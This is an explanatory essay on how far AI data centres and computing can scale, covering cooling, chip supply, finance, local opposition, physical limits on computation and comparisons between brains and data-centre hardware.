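AI data centres pump liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to a separate water loop, which carries it out of the room. Outside, a cooling tower can cool the water by letting some of it evaporate. An air-cooled chiller, which works like a large refrigerator with fans, consumes much less water but generally more electricity.

A gigawatt site needs a flow of about 24 cubic metres of water a second at the same 10 °C rise. Most of this water recirculates, but some is lost through evaporation. Evaporating one kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a tower that removed a full gigawatt this way would lose roughly 36 million litres a day. Over a year, that would be about a fifth of the 17.4 billion gallons (66 billion litres) that all US data centres used directly in 2023.

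American agriculture uses about 2,000 times as much water as those data centres did, so cooling is a small part of national water use. It can still be a serious problem for a dry town with a large site. Air-cooled chillers largely avoid this problem, so water limits the choice of equipment and location more than it limits the maximum size of a data centre.

Heat outside the building can matter as well. The site in Abilene covers about 3.5 square kilometres, so at 1.2 GW it would release around 340 watts of heat per square metre, more than the average sunlight there. Wind carries the heat away, but cooling units that are too close together draw in one another's warm air. A larger site can solve this by spacing the units further apart, which requires more land and longer cables.

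### Chips, finance and neighbours

The supply of chips also limits what a single site can hold. After one factory makes an AI processor, another has to join it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base with very fine wiring. Few factories can do this step, called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory. In October 2025, SK Hynix announced that customers had already bought all the memory it could produce in 2026.

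Chip output has kept growing despite these shortages. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, which is more than Colossus 2 contains.

Finance could become a tighter limit. The cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, so the cost of the largest site rises with its power. If that power kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 10 GW in mid-2029, at a cost of about $380 billion. In June, Epoch AI expected capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, find investors or use their savings. However, an August case study of Anthropic concluded that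 financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Local opposition is growing. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer.

Protests and lawsuits have delayed the start of the Stratos data center in Utah, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. Its backers plan to begin with 1.5 GW, but at its full 9 GW it would use more electricity than the entire state. In New Mexico, the state Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to Project Jupiter in March 2026. Microsoft's planned site in New Jersey has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for its engines.

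Opponents have so far stopped only a small share of construction. AIAIAI.FYI's hand-checked list had eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects in November, compared with 96 that were operating or under construction. The list is probably incomplete, and developers may avoid places where they expect resistance. But a company that loses one site can usually try another state.

### How the 2024 forecast has held up

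In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that sites of 1 to 5 GW and training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by then. It expected companies to run into limits on electricity first, followed by limits on chip manufacturing.

Companies reached the lower end of that range four years early, when New Carlisle and Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt. The largest project under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW with overheads. Total capacity has also grown faster than expected. The forecast implied about 30 GW of AI capacity in the United States by 2030, and the world as a whole had that much by the end of 2025.

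Growth at individual sites may now be slowing. If the record for IT power doubled every ten months from Colossus 2's present size, it would pass 4 GW by mid-2028, and no site in Epoch AI's data comes close. The data include only projects whose construction has begun, so an expansion of an existing site could still reach that level. But delays are more common than early completions. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to have about 5 million H100-equivalents within two years. The latest estimate is 4.5 million, and completion has slipped into 2028.

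The largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have to grow 400-fold to match the forecast. Starting from late 2026, this would take until about August 2030 at fivefold growth a year, or until early 2031 at fourfold.

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 14.4 million H100-equivalents nine months at 30% utilisation. Colossus 2 has about a tenth of that number. According to Kiplinger, the largest site that Epoch AI expects in 2030, Stargate New Mexico, will have 5.1 million. The run would therefore need nearly three sites of that size, or a bigger one that nobody has started to build.

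With today's chips, 14.4 million H100-equivalents would draw about 12 GW of IT power. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, the same amount of computing would need a little under 4 GW with chips sold in mid-2030. This is close to a 2025 forecast by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, reported by Modern Power Systems, that the largest training run in 2030 would draw more than 4 GW.

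By the end of 2025, customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, enough computing for the training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP forecast for 2030. But this hardware was divided among many companies and spread over hundreds of buildings. The run still seems achievable by 2030, though probably only if a developer joins several sites or someone soon begins a much larger one.

### Data centres in orbit

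Some companies want to put data centres in space to avoid the grid, permits and neighbours. Solar panels in a suitable orbit have sunlight almost all the time. In May 2025, ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab in China put 12 computing satellites into orbit. That November, the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100, which it used to run one small language model and train another. Google announced plans to launch two prototypes with TPUs by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

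Space is cold, but it is a poor place to cool a computer. A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. An ideal surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 K, or 27 °C, this is 459 watts. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so it loses 918 watts per square metre, and 1 GW needs:

1,000,000,000 / 918 ≈ 1.1 million square metres, or 1.1 square kilometres

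Hotter radiator panels can be much smaller. At 350 K (77 °C), 0.6 square kilometres would be enough, but the chips would have to tolerate warmer coolant. Real radiators need more area than ideal ones because they radiate less efficiently and absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth. The solar panels would be larger still, at about 3 square kilometres if they turned 25% of sunlight into electricity.

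This is physically possible, and a company could divide the area among thousands of satellites, but the weight makes it difficult. At 5 kilograms per square metre, the radiators for 1 GW would weigh about 5,500 tonnes. A rocket that carries 100 tonnes would need 55 launches to lift them, before counting the chips and solar panels. Google estimated that launch prices might fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would make launching a data centre cost about as much per year of use as the electricity for one on Earth. Technicians also couldn't easily replace failed chips, and a training run would need very fast laser links between satellites.

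A floating data centre would be much easier to cool because seawater can carry its heat away directly. Removing one gigawatt of heat takes about 24 cubic metres of seawater a second if the water warms by 10 °C. Panthalassa has raised $250 million to build wave-powered data centres in the Pacific, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*.

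## The limits that physics sets on any computer

The speed of light and the minimum energy that a calculation needs are fixed, unlike turbine shortages and opposition from neighbours, which companies can deal with by spending more or building elsewhere. Present machines are close to some physical limits and so far from others that those hardly matter. The nearest limit comes from the transistor.

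### How efficient transistors can become

Nearly all chips use a technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), in which transistors switch as electric charge flows on and off them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule this technology could ever deliver. They counted the energy lost in switching transistors and in charging the wires between them:

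energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

N is the number of transistors that switch and Q is the energy lost in each switch. Each switch also charges a wire of length L and capacitance C per metre to a voltage V.

For an operation on 4-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues let N range from 30 to 3,000. The low end is for a bare multiplier with 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The high end allows for the control circuits that real chips need. If every quantity is at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules.

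The wires are hard to improve, since their capacitance per centimetre stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. Lowering the voltage helps more, because halving it cuts the energy used in the wires by three quarters. Present chips run at about 0.7 volts, but below roughly 0.2 volts, current leaking through idle transistors wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves.

The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that energy use grows with the square of the number of bits, so this equals 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, or 207 times what an H100 achieves. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in each direction, so a final improvement of 40-fold or 1,000-fold over the H100 would not be surprising.

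Newer chips have achieved only a small part of this possible improvement. Epoch AI's estimates for late 2026 imply that the best large sites get about 1,240 H100-equivalents from a megawatt of IT power, which would run about 820 actual H100s and their servers. That is a 1.5-fold improvement, and it leaves room for a further improvement of about 140-fold. If efficiency keeps rising by 40% a year, it will reach the central estimate in about 15 years, or in 10 to 20 years given the uncertainty.

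The estimate covers only digital chips that turn the energy of each switch into heat. It excludes optical links, carbon nanotubes and designs that calculate inside the memory, so a new technology could go further. Computing hardware still costs more than the energy it uses. In 2023 an H100 cost $30,000 and would use about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. If chips became much cheaper, electricity would set a minimum price for each operation.

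### The energy cost of erasing a bit

A more general limit applies to any machine that discards information. The physicist Rolf Landauer found in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least this much heat:

k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, or 27 °C, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

*Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the 2000 paper by Lloyd that Bostrom cites, explains why. The laws of physics never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state. So when a computer resets a bit to 0, the information about whether it was 0 or 1 before must remain somewhere in the system. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

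One gigawatt therefore pays for at most:

10^9 / (2.9 × 10^-21) ≈ 3.5 × 10^29 erasures per second

This limit applies to bit erasures, and a FLOP usually erases several bits, so the limit on FLOP/s is lower. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8 if the computer doesn't keep the inputs. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds a little for intermediate steps and assumes 10 erasures per FLOP. A gigawatt would then allow 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP/s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has a peak of about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s per gigawatt of IT power, so it is about 15 million times less efficient than this limit allows. Davidson and colleagues estimate a factor of about 3 million because they start from a more efficient figure of 10^13 FLOP per joule.

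Ordinary chips can't get close to Landauer's minimum. A bit needs an energy barrier 10 to 100 times that minimum to keep thermal noise from flipping it, according to Ho and colleagues. A CMOS chip loses that energy every time it switches. Wires add to this loss. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that wires and the amplifiers along them used 30 to 60% of a chip's energy, and that Landauer's minimum was a very small part of the total.

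The principle also doesn't directly constrain analogue machines, which calculate with continuous quantities instead of bits. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) analyses networks that find an answer by settling into a low-energy state. In theory, such a network needs no energy for inference if it settles slowly enough, but it unavoidably uses some for memory. Any useful machine would have to work at a finite speed, so it would use more energy.

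### Computing without erasing

A computer that never discards information can avoid the energy loss that Landauer's principle requires. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate discards information.

The Toffoli gate can compute AND reversibly. It has three inputs and three outputs, and it leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and running the gate again restores the original state. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps. It can copy the answer, then run the calculation backwards to return its working memory to its starting state without erasing anything.

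Reversible computing takes extra memory and steps. Correcting an error still erases information, because it turns several wrong states into one right state. Sandberg points out that higher energy barriers between 0 and 1 make errors exponentially rarer, and that a reversible machine can recover the energy of the barrier. A machine that learns from a changing world also has to erase some of what it takes in.

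Specialists have been sceptical about building a reversible computer. Markov mentions superconducting circuits at 4 K that released less heat than Landauer's minimum, but they apparently didn't scale to large sizes. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert said that statistical physicists pay little attention to logically reversible computing because they consider it a non-starter. Physics permits such machines, but it would be unwise to count on them when forecasting hardware for the next decade or two.

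### Limits on speed and memory

Several other limits follow from quantum mechanics. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann argued that a computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, this is 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. He based this limit on the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) notes that other physicists have largely disputed his reasoning.

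The Margolus–Levitin theorem of 1998 states that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change into a state fully distinguishable from the original. Lloyd treats each such change as one logical operation, which gives a maximum of 4E/h operations per second. This maximum is the same whether the energy is divided among a few fast gates or many slow ones.

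Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". He assumed that it uses all the energy in its mass (E = mc²) for logic operations. The table compares his results with the other limits.

| Limit | Value for one kilogram in one litre | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann | 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second | All the mass is available as energy for processing |
| Margolus–Levitin | 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second | All the mass is available as energy for logic |
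| Bekenstein | 1.6 × 10^42 bits of memory | Every distinguishable quantum state can store information |
| Lloyd's memory estimate | 2 × 10^31 bits of memory | The matter has turned into radiation |
| Lloyd's "ordinary matter" | 10^40 operations per second | Each atomic nucleus stores a bit and the matter stays intact |

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can hold, based on the region's energy and radius. The limit is 2.6 × 10^43 bits per kilogram per metre of radius, so even a single proton could hold up to 44 bits. Sandberg considers the estimate based on radiation a much stronger limit in practice.

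The one-kilogram ultimate laptop would be a ball of plasma at 590 million K, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in 10 billion operations, removing them would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. Compressing the laptop into a black hole would leave its speed unchanged but cut its memory to 4 × 10^16 bits, and the black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds.

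Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, 10^40 operations per second, is a more useful comparison, but it is also far out of reach. If only one operation in a million erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would release 29 trillion watts of heat, more than humanity's total energy use. Moving data in and out would also be slow. Reading 10^23 bits at 10^12 bits per second would take over 3,000 years.

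Energy alone may not limit a computer's speed. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum system that performs any number of logical steps while passing through only a few fully distinguishable states. Its clock is spread over many steps at once, so each step changes the overall state only slightly. The system can therefore perform arbitrarily many steps per second for a given amount of energy. The clock needs at least one quantum bit per step, so a long calculation takes up a lot of space. Jordan concludes that a real speed limit also requires limits on how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel.

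Present chips are far from all of these limits because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their atoms. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) adds that each ordinary logic gate moves millions of electrons, whereas quantum computers can reach the Margolus–Levitin rate if one counts only the energy of the interactions that drive their gates. Chip designers will run into problems with heat, wiring and errors long before they reach any of the limits in the table.

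### Heat and delay in very large machines

Making a machine bigger creates problems of geometry even if its parts never improve. Its volume grows with the cube of its radius, but its surface grows only with the square. If a solid sphere produces P watts per cubic metre and loses heat only by radiation from a surface at temperature T, its largest possible radius is:

R = 3σT⁴ / P

σ is the radiation constant from the previous section, 5.67 × 10^-8. Sandberg suggests that molecular machinery might begin to fail at about 600 K. At that temperature, a sphere that produced as much heat per litre as a brain could have a radius of only 1.5 metres. One with a radius of 6,000 km, slightly smaller than the Earth, could produce less than 4 milliwatts per cubic metre.

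Pumps and radiators relax this limit, but they take up space. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later post on Sandberg's blog, calculates how much of a spherical computer would have to be cooling pipes. In large spheres, the volume left for computing grows only with the square of the radius. In a kilometre-sized machine with fast, hot components, the computing parts would fill less than 1% of the volume.

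Reversible computers can make better use of a large volume. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) assumes a fixed limit on the power and heat that can cross each square metre of surface. An irreversible computer's speed then grows with its surface area A, while a reversible computer's speed grows with √(A × V), where V is its volume. A sphere with ten times the radius contains 1,000 times as much material, but it computes only 100 times as fast if irreversible and 316 times as fast if reversible. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) finds that only a reversible computer at absolute zero would gain speed in proportion to its volume.

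In some circuits, running at 3% of full speed cuts heat output a thousandfold, so each operation uses about a thirtieth of the energy. A passively cooled sphere of these circuits could then have 1,000 times the radius and a billion times the volume. Even with slower parts, the whole machine would do about 30 million times as many operations per second.

Distance also limits large computers. Light takes 40 milliseconds to cross a spherical computer with a radius of 6,000 km, so all its parts could exchange signals at most 25 times a second, however fast its processors were. Sandberg expects such a machine to have a hierarchy of small units that work quickly and larger groupings that co-ordinate slowly. The whole machine could still act as one system, but only at the speed of its slow co-ordination.

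Sandberg worked out an example called Zeus, a sphere of diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 km and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A diamond sphere with a radius much above 9,760 km would give way under its own gravity. The processors form a layer only 1,350 metres thick, and connections fill the interior. The connections need so much space for a reason similar to the white-matter problem in large brains. A machine with more processors needs more long connections, each of which must also be longer, so the volume of wiring grows with the fourth power of the radius.

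Zeus is heavier than the Earth, but it runs at 4 K, close to the temperature of empty space, and can radiate only 10 gigawatts, roughly eight times the IT power of Colossus 2. Erasing a bit at 4 K takes 1/75 of the energy it takes at room temperature, so Zeus can erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits a second. Refrigerating a computer on Earth would save no energy overall, because even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat back up to room temperature.

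Sandberg gives Zeus 5 × 10^37 processing nodes, but the layer he describes has room for only about 5 × 10^28. If each of those nodes performed 10^12 operations a second, Zeus could erase a bit in only one of every 200 million operations, so it would have to be almost perfectly reversible. The later post similarly concludes that planet-sized computers would have to be reversible or serve mainly as storage, and that asteroid-sized ones would be far easier to build.

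### Is the brain already close to the limit?

If the brain is far less efficient than physics allows, better hardware might do much more thinking with the same power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature. He pointed out that neurons must pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can carry another signal.

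Jacob Cannell, an engineer, argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit for its size. Landauer's minimum at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) per bit, but Cannell calculates that a bit needs closer to 1 eV to be reliable. He assumes that a wire loses about that much energy for every nanometre a bit travels, which agrees well with measurements of real chips. For the brain's wiring, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

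Synapses add a similar amount. Cannell treats the strongest ones as analogue multipliers with roughly 8-bit precision, or 256 levels. Random variation in a flow of N charged particles is about √N, so distinguishing 256 levels takes around 256², or 65,000, particles. He estimates that all the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and that the brain uses about 10 watts for computing.

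In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the blogger DaemonicSigil replied that the energy holding a bit steady doesn't have to become heat, because a machine can in principle recover all but Landauer's minimum. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any energy. Multiplication also doesn't have to be analogue, and an 8-bit digital multiplication could use as little as 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV in Cannell's analysis.

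Cannell replied in the comments that he meant conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. His conclusion assumes that signals and switches lose all their energy as heat, while DaemonicSigil's assumes that future engineers will find practical ways to recover it. Most of their disagreement about physics disappears once both premises are stated. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. Cannell's argument doesn't require it to be.

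They still disagree about which limit matters. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that an AI couldn't suddenly become a million times more efficient on hardware that anyone knows how to build. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a post that offered money for finding errors in Cannell's analysis, calls the appeal to exotic reversible machines an unconvincing reply to this argument. Cannell is probably right about energy per operation on a timescale of a few years. His guess that graphics chips are 10 to 100 times short of their practical limit is fairly close to the 207-fold estimate for CMOS, though both depend on similar assumptions about wires.

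However, his argument doesn't limit the total amount of hardware. One commenter on DaemonicSigil's post said an AI could simply get more GPUs. Cannell replied that this takes time and that Nvidia did not yet make a million high-end GPUs a year. By the end of 2025, customers had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

### How long could the doubling continue?

Bostrom's word "indefinitely" is easiest to test with the recent growth of the largest sites. Suppose one starts with a power of 1 gigawatt and doubles it every ten months. The time it takes to reach a power of P gigawatts is:

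years = 10/12 × log₂(P)

| Level | Power | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Average US electricity generation | 500 to 600 gigawatts | Under 8 years |
| Sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10^17 watts | About 22 years |
| Total output of the Sun | 4 × 10^26 watts | About 49 years |

Heat would become a problem for the planet before the second level. After about 17 years, the site would release 1% as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. If the energy came from fuel or fusion, this would warm the planet by about 0.6 °C, not counting knock-on effects. After 22 years, the site would double the heat the Earth has to shed, and the Earth's radiating temperature would have to rise by nearly 50 °C.

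More efficient chips could extend the growth in computing, but not for long at the present pace. If a site's power stayed at a gigawatt and efficiency alone had to sustain the recent 3.3-fold yearly growth in computing, chips would close the 15-million-fold gap to Landauer's limit in about 14 years.

The present rate of growth therefore has to end within a few decades, even if every engineering and financial problem can be solved. Slower growth could continue much longer. If a site's power use grew by 3% a year, it would take over six centuries to match the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

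### The room left in software, chips and factories

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, tried to estimate the total room for growth. They measure it in "effective compute", where getting the same result with a tenth of the computing counts as having ten times as much hardware. They call their work a rough research note.

| Source of growth | Estimated room |
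|---|---|
| Software | 10^13-fold |
| Chip technology | 200-fold with present methods, 10^6-fold near Landauer's limit |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | 10^5-fold |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | A further 10^9-fold |

These multiply to 10^24 with energy from the Earth and 10^33 with the whole output of the Sun. Reversible computing could raise both figures.

The production estimate is the easiest to check. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and they suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold. They also suppose that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, so this would require half of all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, which is physically possible but would leave little of the planet for anything else. Together,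 the two increases would allow production to grow 300,000-fold, which would take about 15 years at one doubling every ten months.

The software estimate is much more speculative. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP and assumed that training a future model, GPT-6, would take 10^29. If each operation in the model were as useful as one in the brain, people would learn 100,000 times more efficiently. They then multiplied this by another 10^4 to 10^12, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. The middle of the resulting range is 10^13.

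Both steps could be wrong by a large factor. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, took only about 500 times as much computing as their figure for a human lifetime. If a model trained with that much computing could match what a person learns, the first step would shrink from 100,000 to 500 and the total would fall to about 10^11. They put the uncertainty in the second step at a factor of 100 million, and no physical law like Landauer's sets a minimum amount of computing for a given ability.

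## Comparing brains and data centres in the same units

Davidson and colleagues assume 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime, which is about what a brain would perform in 30 years at 10^15 FLOP/s. Nobody can measure that rate directly, because neurons don't add and multiply pairs of numbers. Comparing a brain with a computer requires deciding which part of the computer corresponds to which part of the brain, and that choice can change the result by many powers of ten.

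### What to set against a neuron

A neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses, while a transistor only switches a current, though both are small parts that either pass on a signal or don't. Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, has about 20 billion transistors, so five V100s have more transistors than a brain has neurons, but the two counts don't measure equivalent parts.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses the V100 to show how inaccurate this kind of counting can be. Someone who knew only that the chip has 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks a billion times a second might estimate that it performs one FLOP per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is 200,000 times too high. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, partly because a single 8-bit multiplication takes around 3,000 transistors.

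A whole chip is also a poor match for a neuron, because it does far more. A single chip can run a program that writes essays. In early November 2026, Colossus 2 had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so counting each one as a neuron would give the site less than 1/70,000 of the neurons in a human brain.

A neuron might also correspond to a program. Carlsmith describes how David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. They needed a large network, which takes about 10^10 FLOP/s to run. At that rate, an H100 could simulate about 100,000 neurons, and simulating a whole brain would take 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this result little weight on its own, because a smaller network might be good enough.

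Synapses and parameters are a closer match. A parameter multiplies the signal that passes between two units of an artificial network, much as the strength of a synapse determines how much one neuron influences another, and learning changes both. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 33 times the number of neurons in a brain. But a brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, 36 to 360 times K3's parameter count.

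Synapses and parameters still work very differently. A synapse acts only when a signal arrives, may fail to pass the signal on, and changes in strength throughout life. A parameter gives the same result every time and normally stays fixed after training, and a chip can apply it to text from many users at once.

Estimates of the brain's storage range from about twice K3's 1.56 terabytes (TB) to several hundred times as much. Carlsmith cites figures from a quarter of a bit to at least 4.7 bits per synapse, which would give a brain's synapses a total capacity of anywhere from 3 TB to about 600 TB or more.

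### How much computing would match a brain?

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for his Open Philanthropy report, including the physicists David Wolpert and Jess Riedel. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not whether a better design would need fewer.

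His main method counts the signals that arrive at synapses:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second

The brain's energy supply makes it very unlikely that neurons fire about 100 times a second, as many earlier estimates assumed. According to one calculation that Carlsmith cites, if neurons in the cortex fired just 1.8 times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

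Carlsmith then allows between 1 and 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. One FLOP is enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. A hundred is enough to model how a signal's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds (ms), and some other complications. Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of roughly 10^11 neurons. Carlsmith thinks learning also fits within this range, though he considers it one of the largest uncertainties. He expects slower chemical signals and the brain's other cells to add little.

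The table compares this range with his other estimates.

| Method | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Count the signals at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scale up Hans Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scale up recent neural-network models of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scale up image-recognition software to the visual cortex, then the brain | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Apply AI Impacts' ratio of communication to arithmetic in supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
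| Apply Landauer's limit to 20 watts at body temperature | At most 7 × 10^21 |

The retina is attractive because scientists understand it better than most of the brain. Moravec, a robotics researcher, assumed that each of its million output cells reports edges and movement in one patch of the image. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, and ten images a second were enough:

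1,000,000 cells × 100 calculations × 10 images per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as large as the retina, depending on whether the measure is mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. The retina does things that Moravec left out, such as anticipating motion and adjusting to different light levels. Newer models predict the retina's output well but use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as he allowed. It isn't clear how much of that computing they need.

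Landauer's limit gives a maximum only if each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and one FLOP is enough to replace that operation. Several of the experts found these assumptions plausible, but they don't follow from the physics alone.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He calls the ends of his main range "neither principled nor fully independent", so the range is not a statistical confidence interval.

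### Why the true figure might be higher or lower

The strongest reason to expect a higher number is that Carlsmith's estimate counts no computation at a synapse when no signal arrives. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Some neurons also work with much finer timing, such as those in an owl's hearing system, which respond to time differences of less than 10 microseconds. The branches of a neuron may also do their own calculations, which could be why Beniaguev's group needed such a large network.

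A more general reason for caution is that scientists know little about which biological details matter. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. The lack of such a simulation doesn't show that the missing details need a lot of computing.

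Simulating a machine's parts usually takes far more computation than doing the machine's job. A transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, an old microprocessor, took about a million clock cycles on a modern computer for each cycle of the original. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same thing. About ten variables can describe most of the activity recorded in local networks of thousands of neurons.

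Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing. Language models, which have improved enormously since he wrote, are further evidence for lower numbers. A model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token. Even a model with a trillion active parameters would need only about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below his main range, to write at the speed of speech (about 3.3 tokens a second). But a brain does more than write, and it keeps learning while it works.

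### The largest site, measured in brains

The table uses figures from Epoch AI for Colossus 2 in early November 2026, before the site grew by about a third. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the site's 1.1 million H100-equivalents had a peak of 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

| Measure | One brain | Colossus 2 | Number of brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, low estimate | 10^13 FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 110 million |
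| Arithmetic, central estimate | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 1.1 million |
| Arithmetic, high estimate | 10^17 FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 11,000 |
| Arithmetic, one network per neuron | 10^21 FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s | 1 |
| Electricity | 20 W | 946 MW | 47 million |
| Fast memory | 100 to 1,000 TB | About 89,000 TB | 90 to 900 |

The memory figures assume one byte per synapse and 80 gigabytes (GB) per H100-equivalent. The site matches far fewer brains in memory than in arithmetic. But copies of one model can share a single set of parameters, so memory would limit the number of different minds more than the number of copies.

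By the central estimate, the site needs about 850 watts to do the work of one 20-watt brain, which makes the brain about 43 times as efficient. But this ratio depends on the estimate used. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain is more than 4,000 times as efficient as the chips, while at 10^13 the chips are about twice as efficient as the brain. The two are equal at about 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is well within Carlsmith's range.

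Even if the brain is 43 times as efficient, buildings and equipment would cost more than electricity. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the 850 watts for each brain-equivalent would cost less than 10 cents an hour. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the buildings and equipment would cost about $32,000.

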